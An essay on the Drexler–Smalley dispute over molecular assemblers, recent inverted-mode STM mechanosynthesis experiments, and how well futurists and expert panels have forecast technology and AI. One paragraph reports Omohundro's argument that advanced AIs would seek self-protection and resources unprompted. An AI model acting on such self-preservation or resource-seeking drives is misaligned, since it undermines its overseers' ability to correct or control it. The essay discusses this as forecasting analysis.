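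The method cannot predict dates, as Drexler has often acknowledged. He uses microchips to explain why. Physicists in the mid-1950s could see that tiny circuits were possible but could not have foreseen the many manufacturing tricks that made them practical. At a Senate hearing in 1992, Al Gore asked him what advances to expect by 2010 if nanotechnology received as much support as biotechnology had. Drexler answered that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave but not how fast a research programme would progress.

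*Theoretical Applied Science*, an essay by the computer scientist Nick Szabo, defends the work on similar grounds and calls hopes for near-term diamond assemblers "false optimism". But *Engines of Construction* predicts that these developments will "sweep the world within ten to fifty years", or between 1996 and 2036, a range that follows from neither the cell nor the physics of molecular machines.

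## Objections to molecular assemblers and the experiments that followed

In September 2001 Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes (hollow cages of carbon atoms), wrote an article in *Scientific American* about the molecular robots that Drexler had imagined. In its heading, as Drexler cites it, the answer to how soon people would see such robots was "never". Smalley was not hostile to nanotechnology, and he said that reading *Engines of Creation* had got him started in the field.

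Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003, and he and Smalley continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* that December. Baum (2003) introduced their four letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. He wrote that they disagreed about whether devices that position molecules for precise reactions "in almost any environment" are physically possible.

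### Fingers, enzymes and water

Smalley had two objections. The first, "fat fingers", is that an assembler could not fit enough manipulators around a reaction. Several atoms shift at once when a chemical bond forms, and Smalley assumed that each would need its own manipulator, itself made of atoms. The second, "sticky fingers", is that an atom would bond to the manipulator holding it, so the manipulator could not release it in the right place.

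Drexler answered that assemblers would have no such fingers. He proposed to position whole reactive molecules, in which bonds between neighbouring atoms already hold each atom in place. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes also work without fingers. This is a good use of the argument from nature, because Smalley had made a general claim about what it takes to control a reaction, and every living cell is a counterexample.

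Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked what else the assembler would then need from the cell. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, so they cannot build anything unstable in water. Organisms make no steel, titanium or silicon crystals. An assembler with enzyme-like tools would therefore be limited to roughly the materials found in living things. To make other materials, an assembler would have to work without such tools, using a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

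Both men were now appealing to the cell, but they drew opposite conclusions. Drexler took it to show that molecules can react precisely without fingers, while Smalley took it to show that precision requires a large folded molecule and a liquid around it. Drexler's inference is sound, but it does not show that a dry machine could do without the enzyme. Smalley's inference is weaker, because evolution may never have come near the alternatives. He also overstated the need for water, since chemists had known from the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with almost none.

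In his second letter, Drexler moved away from biology and described factories with "no enzymes, no living cells", only computers, conveyors and positioning devices. Molecules in a flask meet at random, so chemists rely on differences in reactivity. Drexler's machine would bring together only chosen molecules, at a chosen angle, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. He expected suitable reactions to run about a million times a second, as reliably as computer switches. If a set-up gave the wrong product, engineers could change the molecules, their positions or their surroundings, or build something else.

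He also pointed out that chemists already make diamond and semiconductors from gases, without any liquid, which answers Smalley's point about water. But those gases react all over a surface, and an assembler has to confine the reaction to one chosen spot.

Smalley agreed that a robot arm could push two molecules into reacting, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". The atoms have to follow a particular path through a vast number of possible arrangements, and an arm that moves in only a few directions cannot steer them all. He suspected that the reactions that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list". This was better than his objection about fingers, because chemists could test it one reaction at a time. Drexler replied with calculations in his letters, but cited no experiment in which a machine had built anything this way.

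### Soft machines and hard ones

The physicist Richard Jones accepts cells as proof that radical nanotechnology is possible, but not necessarily Drexler's version of it. By "radical nanotechnology" he means working machines on the scale of single molecules, as opposed to materials with a fine structure. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he writes that he found no violations of physical law and no obvious errors in *Nanosystems*, but that cells work on different principles from Drexler's design.

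The molecular world is unlike a workshop because surrounding molecules constantly jostle small objects, an effect called Brownian motion, and because the forces between surfaces are strong. If an engineer makes a part a thousand times smaller in every dimension, its weight falls a billionfold but its surface area only a millionfold, so sticking matters far more than weight.

A shrunken gearbox would have to overcome random molecular motion and the attraction between surfaces, whereas a cell uses both. Random motion, rather than a mechanical arm, brings a ribosome its next amino acid. Carrier molecules bump into the ribosome, and one that matches the next instruction stays long enough to react. Attraction between surfaces helps fold proteins and holds the ribosome's parts together. Soft, flexible parts suit these conditions, so the ribosome is good evidence that soft machines can work in warm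 water, but poor evidence that diamond gears would turn without sticking.

Jones expected the trouble to be worst in ordinary surroundings and milder at very low temperatures in a vacuum. Drexler's calculations show that a stiff enough arm can hold its tip steady even at room temperature, which answers part of the objection, but they do not deal with sticking. Jones also complained that many vital components in *Nanosystems* are "black boxes", because Drexler says what they should do without working out how they would do it.

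The advocates also disagreed about which route to take. Drexler wanted to start with soft molecules such as proteins, though it was unclear how anyone would get from those to hard machinery. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle wanted to build diamond structures directly. Jones concluded that diamond-based nanotechnology would be much harder than its supporters thought, but he did not call it impossible. He also doubted that it would be worth the cost. Diamond makes strong structures, but strength matters less in computing, energy and medicine, where he thought softer methods could have a larger effect sooner.

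#### Moriarty on untested steps

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, debated the chemistry with Chris Phoenix in the comments under Jones's post. Phoenix was from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that studied the consequences of molecular manufacturing. He held that for many purposes the choice of chemistry mattered less than the ability to do engineering design. Moriarty replied that the individual reactions are the technology's "machine language", comparable to the basic instructions of a computer processor, so no design that depends on them will work unless they do.

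His reason for doubt was that atoms at the surface of a crystal have spare bonds and often rearrange themselves to use these up. The point where a machine has to add an atom may therefore no longer be where the designer put it. Moriarty thought Drexler had chosen well with hydrogen-coated diamond, which is one of the few surfaces that avoid this problem.

In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms. Some 15 years later, Moriarty knew of no experiment that had carried out even one of the reaction steps in *Nanosystems*, and of no group that was trying. Because nobody had attempted the steps, the lack of results is little evidence that they would fail, but nobody could compare Drexler's predicted error rates with a measurement either.

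### The 2006 review

Drexler had asked for an independent review in both of his letters to Smalley. Congress ordered one in December 2003, but on "molecular self-assembly", which was closer to what chemists already did. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), widened the question to include systems that could build complex products from molecular parts.

Self-assembly can make materials and simple devices, but simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors. Every added part brings another chance of a mistake, so beyond a certain complexity almost no product comes out right. Cells and factories deal with this by sorting, checking and purifying parts along the way.

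The committee was more cautious about Drexler's factories. To make large objects, they would need very few errors, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency. The committee accepted that the arguments used established science, but it found feasibility hard to judge because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable once built, but not how to build it, and the tools for building it did not exist.

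The committee therefore called for experiments. It lacked confidence in any prediction of the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that assemblers could achieve, or of which line of research would be best. It compared Drexler's work to Tsiolkovsky's paper on rockets and to studies of space elevators, cables that would carry loads to orbit. A satellite reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, while nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison leaves open whether assemblers will be built.

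### Placing carbon two atoms at a time

The experiments took almost two decades to appear. Freitas, Merkle and a few others published papers calculating how tools might build diamond. The last of these came out in 2011, according to *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry*, a post on Somewhereville by a researcher in the field. Patent applications followed instead. In August 2025 CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, released its first experimental paper on molecular tools. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote the three papers that followed. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company have paid for the work.

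A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal needle over a surface. A voltage drives a small current across the gap, and the current depends so steeply on the distance that researchers can use it to measure the height of individual atoms. The needle can also move atoms. But researchers seldom know exactly how the atoms at its point are arranged, and the arrangement can change when the needle touches something, so it is hard to repeat a reaction.

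Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, swapped the roles of the probe and the surface. Their probe is a silicon pyramid with a flat top tens of nanometres across, which they clean by heating it to 1,200 °C. The surface opposite carries scattered upright molecules, each of which acts as the needle. When the probe passes over a molecule, the current produces an image of the probe's flat top, where the building takes place. The researchers can then move the same spot on the flat top to another molecule and use it as a fresh tool or to check the result.

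Each tool molecule has about 50 atoms. Three legs attach it to the silicon, and a rigid cage holds it upright. Two carbon atoms sit at the top, covered by a protective iodine atom. A higher voltage removes the iodine and leaves the carbon highly reactive. The researchers line it up with a target, set the voltage to zero and bring the surfaces together. If nothing happens, they try again, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper each time, about a third of the length of an ordinary carbon–carbon bond.

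In their first demonstration, they pulled a single hydrogen atom off the silicon at 4.4 K, just above absolute zero. They calculated that at a larger separation, the energy barrier to this reaction is about 3,000 times the typical thermal energy at that temperature, so heat could not have driven it. The barrier falls to zero as the surfaces approach each other. Posch (2026), in *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, contrasts this kind of direct manipulation with ordinary synthesis, where chemists combine compounds and leave them to react.

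In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) went on to add atoms. They coated the silicon with hydrogen and removed two hydrogen atoms to create a reactive site. When they pressed a tool carrying two carbon atoms against the site and withdrew it, the carbon atoms usually stayed behind and formed a bridge between two silicon atoms. The group arranged nine such pairs in the shape of an X. They also pressed new pairs onto pairs already in place to make chains of four carbon atoms, a structure not previously reported on silicon.

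A month later, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, June 2026) described what happens on bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating. The table gives the main results from all three papers.

| Operation | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 4.4 K | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| Place a carbon pair at a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Place a second pair beside the first | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) |
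| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Extend the neighbouring pair as well | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 (100%) |
| Remove a silicon atom with the same redesigned tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 (100%) |

The 54 percent result on bare silicon is close to what Smalley would have predicted. Pressing the molecules together caused a reaction, but the tool often pulled out a silicon atom instead of leaving its carbon behind. Even when the carbon stayed, it could settle in several arrangements. The researchers then changed the surroundings and the tool, as Drexler had recommended in 2003. Cowie and colleagues coated the surface and prepared the sites, and the carbon went where they wanted it more than nine times in ten. Blue and colleagues replaced the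 germanium atom in the tool's cage with carbon and shortened the tool's legs, and it removed silicon every time.

The results also support the review committee's wish for experiments. When a tool withdraws, either its own bond to the carbon breaks or the carbon's new bond to the silicon does. The calculated strengths of these bonds differ by only about 1 percent. That difference suggests that the carbon should stay on the tool, but in practice it nearly always came off. A fuller simulation of the whole movement did reproduce the transfer.

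#### How good the evidence is

Because the microscope does not identify atoms directly, the researchers infer what they have made by comparing its images with simulated ones and by noting how the tool's own images change after it loses its carbon. The match is close for the single carbon pairs, but the simulated image of the four-carbon chain has a feature that the real one lacks, which Cowie and colleagues attribute to limited resolution. They have other reasons for thinking they made the chain, including a calculation that it is much more stable than the alternatives, but its identification is less secure than that of the pairs.

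All three papers are preprints. *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication based on inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy and molecular tools*, a 2026 conference abstract by Blue, Ahmed and colleagues, lists the two papers from 2025 as submitted for peer review. All the authors work or have worked for a company that hopes to sell the technology and has applied for patents on it. Blue and colleagues say their underlying data are not public. No other laboratory appears to have repeated the experiments, which need purpose-built probes and tool molecules. The closest outside work Cowie and colleagues cite is a 2023 paper on transferring single gold atoms with a carbon-based tool.

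### Which objections the experiments answer

Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* presents the experiments as substantial support for Drexler. Its publisher has an interest in the answer because it promotes cryonics, the preservation of people at low temperature after death in the hope of reviving them, and revival might one day need molecular repair. The paper's main conclusion is still fair: in these limited systems, the fat and sticky fingers were design problems, not fundamental barriers. A tool of about 50 atoms, far smaller than an enzyme, held a piece of carbon, put it in a chosen place and let go, without any liquid. Smalley's claim that any such system needs a liquid is therefore wrong for these reactions.

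His suspicion about the short list has held so far. The list in these three papers has about four entries: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, attaching carbon to silicon and attaching carbon to carbon. Moriarty's complaint that nobody had tried the basic steps no longer applies, though nobody has yet used these tools to build diamond.

The experiments do little to answer Jones's objection. They took place in a vacuum a few degrees above absolute zero, where he expected Brownian motion to cause the least trouble, and a large laboratory instrument supplied all the movement. The apparatus had no molecular gears or bearings. Biostasis correctly points out that a machine need not run in the conditions in which it was made, as computer chips show. To answer Jones, though, somebody would still have to build a rigid molecular machine and run it at a higher temperature.

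### What still separates them from an assembler

An assembler would have to do far more operations, much faster and with far fewer mistakes. To make two four-carbon chains side by side, the researchers need four successful placements in a row. If they do not repair any errors, the chance of this is

*0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84 ≈ 0.70*

At 93 percent per step, a sequence of 100 steps would succeed about once in 1,400 attempts. All 163 attempts to remove silicon succeeded, but that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 2 percent.

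Errors need not accumulate if someone can find and correct them. The inverted microscope makes this easier because the researchers can inspect the site after each step. Blue and colleagues once noticed that an operation had left a stray silicon atom on the surface, and they removed it with another tool. A practical system would need a reliable way to correct every common error, and would have to apply it without a person studying the images.

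Speed is a larger problem. A cube of diamond a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about 180 billion atoms. A single machine that placed two atoms per operation and performed one operation a minute, which would be fast for the present method, would take about 170,000 years to build the cube. At the million operations a second that Drexler expected, it would take about a day. A factory would also need enormous numbers of machines working side by side, but the experiments used one microscope at a time.

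The tools are also a limitation. Each one can deliver its carbon only once, and nobody has shown how to reload a used tool in place. Chemists make the tools by ordinary methods and scatter them over the surface, where some land the wrong way up. So far the researchers have made flat patterns, short chains and small pits in a silicon surface. They have not built a working part, let alone one that could help build the next machine.

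### What became of the forecasts

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wrote that a fabricator, a small machine for molecular manufacturing, was plausible "within a decade" and perhaps sooner. Jones, who quoted this in the mid-2000s, called that timeline highly implausible even if all the science were already in place. He was right. There is still no fabricator, and by the mid-2010s nobody had published an experiment with the kind of tool that CBN later used.

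Writing about the Drexler and Smalley debate in 2003, Kurzweil expected molecular assembly to bring wide benefits by the 2020s. In late 2026 that looks very unlikely, since the decade has only three years left and the best experiments join four carbon atoms in a row. People have received billions of doses of COVID-19 vaccines that carry their genetic material in particles of fat about 100 nanometres wide, but those particles assemble themselves in water, without an assembler. They therefore fit Jones's expectation that soft nanotechnology would matter sooner, rather than Kurzweil's.

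Smalley's "never" is harder to check than a predicted date, because it could still prove wrong however much time passes. In 2000 he offered a rule of thumb that Drexler later quoted back at him: scientists who say something is possible are probably underestimating how long it will take, and those who say it is impossible are probably wrong. So far the advocates' dates have been too early, and Smalley's own claim about dry chemistry has turned out to be wrong, at least for a few reactions.

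The 2006 committee estimated when a rival method, the optical patterning that chip makers use, could reach the scale of atoms. The narrowest wires chip makers produced were then about 90 nanometres wide. The committee calculated that if the width continued to halve every five years, factories would reach atomic scale in about 40 years. By 2025 the narrowest wires on commercial chips were roughly 10 nanometres wide, so the width had halved about three times in 20 years instead of four. The committee had warned that ordinary transistors would stop working before they reached atomic size, and that chip makers might then have no reason to keep shrinking them.

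## How futurists become confident, and how well forecasts have done

Smalley and the advocates of assemblers were all confident, and all turned out to be at least partly wrong. Futurists often come to treat a technology as settled by asking critics to prove it impossible, pointing to the mistakes of past sceptics, and counting the many ways it might be done. Each of these arguments has some merit, but none is a basis for predicting when the technology will arrive.

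### Asking critics for a proof of impossibility

In his 1981 paper Drexler argued that anyone who denied that advanced molecular machinery was feasible had to defend one of three claims: that people would never learn to design proteins, that proteins could not form complex machines, or that protein machines could not build a second generation of machines from harder materials. He wanted critics to name a general principle that rules out success, because engineers could answer an objection to one design by choosing another.

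That is a fair demand to make of someone who says "never", as Smalley did, because "never" covers every possible design, but not of a critic who says only that nobody has shown the thing can be built. No known principle rules out a material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure, yet after a century of research on superconductors nobody has a confirmed example. Critics may be unable to name an obstacle because there is none, or because research hasn't gone far enough to find one.

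*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses a milder version of this habit. It discusses the claim, made by Yudkowsky and others, that an advanced AI would behave dangerously unless its designers programmed it exceptionally well. Critics had often suggested easy ways to remove the danger, and each time the claim's defenders found a flaw. The paper treats this record as evidence for the claim but "obviously not" as proof. The record is limited evidence, since it mainly shows that quick objections fail.

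*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) places the burden of proof on people who think AI will inevitably transform society, and distinguishes them from people who think it probably will. The philosopher Nick Bostrom belongs to the more cautious group. He thought the outcome depended on technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and he considered both likely but not guaranteed. Fisher and Severini are right that calling the transformation inevitable requires much more support than calling it likely. Calling it impossible requires just as much support as calling it inevitable, and someone who makes neither claim has no burden of proof.

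### Learning from sceptics' mistakes

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke drew a law from sceptics' mistakes: when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he calls it impossible, he is very probably wrong. Clarke blamed many such errors on a "failure of nerve", in which people have all the relevant facts but refuse to accept what follows from them. Newcomb's view of flight was one of his examples.

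Clarke's law leaves out the sceptics who were right, because people soon forget both them and the ideas they dismissed. Suppose inventors propose 200 bold ideas, of which 100 would work. Experts dismiss 20 of the good ideas and 90 of the bad ones. A collection of famous mistakes will include only the 20 wrong dismissals, even though 90 of the 110 dismissals, or 82 percent, were right.

Forecasters who correct for old mistakes can overcorrect, as the American physicist Gerard O'Neill did. The programmer Dan Luu, who reviewed futurists' methods and accuracy in 2022, reports that O'Neill noticed earlier writers had underestimated the speed of progress in spaceflight, and so he expected huge advances. In 1981 O'Neill wrote that a fleet of reusable vehicles of 1990s design could carry several hundred million people a year into space and back, and that many space colonies would exist by about 2010.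 Fewer than a thousand people have ever reached orbit. Earlier forecasters had been too cautious, but that was not evidence of what a launch would cost in 1990.

Sceptics reason in the same way from enthusiasts' mistakes. In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus described AI research as a cycle of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and he predicted that the optimism of the time would fade too. He was right, but no one can tell from such a pattern when it will end.

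### Counting the routes

People can be confident that a thing will be built without knowing how, if there seem to be many ways to build it. Fisher and Severini recount that Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, wrote in 1983 that the technical process leading to superhuman intelligence could not yet be predicted but was "not important". Kurzweil grants that each technology eventually stops improving, but expects a new one to take over every time. O'Neill argued that people could safely have predicted the car before anyone invented the internal combustion engine, because steam would also have worked.

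O'Neill's example is a good one, since steam cars did run on public roads. The numbers show how powerful this kind of argument can be. Suppose a technology requires five steps, each with an independent 50 percent chance of success. The chance that all five succeed is

*0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03*

Now suppose each step has three independent routes, and each route has a 50 percent chance. A step fails only if all three of its routes fail, so it succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. The chance of completing all five is then

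*0.875⁵ ≈ 0.51*

Adding two routes to each step raised the project's chance of success from 3 percent to about 50 percent, but the routes may share a cause of failure. If the three routes to each step always succeed or fail together, they are no better than one, and the project's chance is still 3 percent. If they succeed or fail together half the time and are otherwise independent, each step has a chance of about 69 percent and the whole project about 15 percent.

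The same calculation can mislead sceptics, because a critic can make almost any project look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps and treating them as independent. If the five steps, rather than the routes, depend on a common factor, such as whether a single theory of how minds work is correct, success at one step makes success at the others more likely. In the extreme case, where all five steps succeed or fail together, the whole project has a 50 percent chance, not 3 percent.

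The physicist Michio Kaku's 1997 forecast for computing included several alternative routes. According to Luu, he expected the usual way of printing chips with ultraviolet light to reach its limit, then X-rays or electron beams to replace it, and finally optical, molecular or DNA computers to replace the microprocessor by 2020. None of those computers was ready in time. Each had to catch up with silicon while thousands of engineers kept improving it.

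### Dated predictions of AI

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, collected 257 published predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and colleagues found these dates little better than random guesses. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, so experts disagreed with each other about as much as non-experts did.

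More than a third of the predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years after the date of writing, and predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern. This suggests that forecasters often choose a date that feels reasonably far away rather than basing it on evidence about AI. It doesn't prove the later predictions wrong, since someone who always says "in 20 years" will eventually be right if AI ever arrives. Armstrong's group found no support for the popular suspicion that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

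Research on expertise makes the poor results less surprising. Experts tend to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and learn quickly whether they were right. People who forecast human-level AI face a unique event and may wait decades for an answer. The difficulty of forecasting also depends on what kind of work remains. Armstrong's group distinguish "grind", where more effort brings fairly predictable progress, from "insight", which requires a new idea. Engineers made chips smaller at a fairly steady rate for decades, whereas nobody can say when a mathematician will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. Trends can help to date general AI if it needs only grind, but the range of plausible dates is much wider if it needs insight.

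#### Five famous cases

Armstrong and his co-authors also examined five well-known predictions in detail. The oldest is the 1955 proposal for a summer conference at Dartmouth College, where AI began as a field. Its four organisers, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. They also expected ten carefully chosen scientists to make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstract concepts in one summer. The conjecture is still respectable, but progress took far longer than they expected.

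Armstrong's group say that, by any reasonable standard of the time, the Dartmouth organisers deserved more trust than Dreyfus, because they had built computers and programming languages and he was a philosopher with no background in computing. Yet Dreyfus correctly saw that ambiguity and context in language would cause computers serious trouble. He then went too far, writing that "the boundary may be near" and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and in 1967 he lost a game of chess to a program.

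John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could behave like a Chinese speaker without understanding Chinese. His argument makes no forecast, so Armstrong's group drew some forecasts from the intuitions behind it. One was that AI based on hand-written symbols would fail, which it largely did. Another was that projects using brain-like components would do better than projects that copied only what the mind does. In 2014, the group considered it too early to judge this second forecast. It looks doubtful now because the leading systems run on ordinary chips, though they use networks loosely inspired by neurons.

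Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that advanced AIs would try to protect themselves and acquire resources even if nobody had programmed them to. Armstrong's group found that he had made a strong case that AIs could develop such drives, but that he needed several further assumptions to show that they very probably would. People make a similar leap when they conclude that general AI will be built because it could be.

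### How to score a futurist

The remaining case was Kurzweil, whose 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained many predictions for 2009. Armstrong's group split these into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 judgements.

| Judgement | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
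| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Could not classify | 11% |

The first two rows add up to 42 percent, which Armstrong's group thought impressive for ten-year predictions, many of them quite specific. Kurzweil's own side counted 127 of 147 predictions correct in a different list, or 86 percent. One of Kurzweil's admirers cited a Wikipedia list for that figure, but Luu checked the list and found only 7 percent correct. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and his volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false.

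Part of the spread comes from using different lists. The rest arises because every scorer has to decide whether to count a prediction that came true two years late, or a predicted gadget that exists but that hardly anyone uses, and whether a sentence with three claims is one prediction or three. A scorer who likes the futurist can make each of these choices in the futurist's favour without saying anything false. Using several independent volunteers helps reduce this bias, so Luu's figure, which comes from one grader, deserves more caution than the figure from Armstrong's group.

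A percentage correct also ignores difficulty. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, mostly because Caplan makes very conservative predictions and bets against people who make rash ones. If forecasters state probabilities, there is a better measure, the Brier score. For each prediction it is

*(stated probability − outcome)²*

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A person who says 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating or by hiding behind caution.

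Kurzweil mostly gave no probabilities. If he had been certain of every statement, his average Brier score on the judgements that the volunteers could classify would have been about 0.52, twice as bad as saying 50 percent each time. That score would show that he was overconfident, but not that he knew little. A well-informed reader in 1999 would probably have given many of those statements much less than a 50 percent chance, and nearly half came true, which suggests that he knew something.

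#### Luu's review

Luu took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia to avoid choosing only the bad ones. All of them did poorly. Kaku, who had called Kurzweil's predictions "preposterous", scored 3 percent, based on about half of a book. The business writer Patrick Dixon scored 10 percent. Several others made too few clear predictions to score, or none that had come true.

According to Luu, the weakest forecasters apply one big idea to every subject and don't study their past mistakes. His clearest example is Kurzweil's forecast of life expectancy. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu finds that the actual annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and was not accelerating. Kurzweil postponed the date as it approached, and by 2016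 he was predicting the same thing for 2029.

Luu contrasts these writers with people who knew one field deeply, such as the early leaders of Microsoft and the software engineer Steve Yegge, whose predictions were 50 percent accurate. He admits that he picked these examples from memory after everyone on the Wikipedia list had failed, so the comparison is biased. Yegge and the Microsoft leaders were also predicting the future of their own industry, which is probably easier than predicting the future of everything. Luu's advice is still sensible, and it fits the finding by Armstrong's group that a forecast is only as good as the model behind it and that the forecaster's fame adds little.

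Holden Karnofsky reached a milder verdict on two other futurists, Clarke and Isaac Asimov. He writes on Cold Takes that they were neither infallible nor "blindly casting about", and that Clarke was right about as often as Asimov, but his correct predictions were less impressive. Karnofsky concedes that there is no clear benchmark for a good record, so a critic can accept the same count of hits and misses and still call the record bad.

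### Sceptics' forecasts

Sceptics have been badly wrong too. Landgrebe and Smith's argument that no machine could master conversation looked doubtful within a few years. When forecasts include probabilities, such errors can be measured. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Their Brier scores on the question were therefore about 0.84 and 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

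One bad miss does not make someone a bad forecaster, since events with a 2.3 percent chance do sometimes happen, but the error seems to be repeating. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The record was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts expected 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours, close to what the panel had expected for the end of the year.

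Enthusiasts did better on recent short-range questions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that forecasters in its survey for 2025 were about right on AI test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. They were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Their success supports their judgement about the next year's test scores, but it is much weaker evidence for their view of 2030, because someone can predict a trend accurately for twelve months and still be wrong about where it leads.

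### What experts expect now

In the same 2026 panel, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that general AI exists. To meet the institute's demanding standard, a commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

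Panellists then gave a year, assuming AGI arrives this century. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance of AGI this century, and their median year was 2047. These years apply only if AGI arrives this century, a condition news reports can easily drop by writing "experts expect AGI by 2050". Multiplying by the experts' 80 percent gives about a 40 percent chance by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The chance reaches 50 percent around 2057, though combining medians like this is only approximate.

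The question also asks what panellists will agree on, which is not quite the same as whether AGI will exist. For an earlier question, panellists had similarly predicted how other people would answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented the results as plain probabilities. The institute corrected the report after readers pointed this out.

A median also hides how much the experts differ. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts fell far short of the warnings from the heads of AI companies.

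#### Two wordings, 56 years apart

AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys of AI researchers. It published the fourth survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 replies. Only about 10 percent responded, and researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

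AI Impacts asks about human-level performance in two ways. Some researchers estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when people could build machines to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the year by which the chance reaches 50 percent in the combined answers. The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which gave them as 45 years away for tasks and 122 for occupations. The dates for occupations in the next two rounds come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

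| Survey taken | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date researchers give for every occupation should therefore be no later than their date for every task, yet it is later by more than half a century every time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that full automation also requires companies to adopt the machines. Some respondents may have read the question about occupations that way, but it asks only whether people could build the machines. Another possibility is that "every task" makes people think of tests and puzzles, while "every occupation" makes them think of nurses and plumbers. AI Impacts doesn't know the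 reason for the gap, but many researchers cannot have had a settled date in mind when they answered.

The wording of the survey question makes a smaller difference. Respondents who are given a year and asked for the probability tend to imply later dates than those who are given a probability and asked for the year. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of a single year. It pools answers to both wordings from an earlier round and estimates a 20 percent chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. *Futurism's Track Record* also advises forecasters to keep wide ranges on the timing of any innovation.

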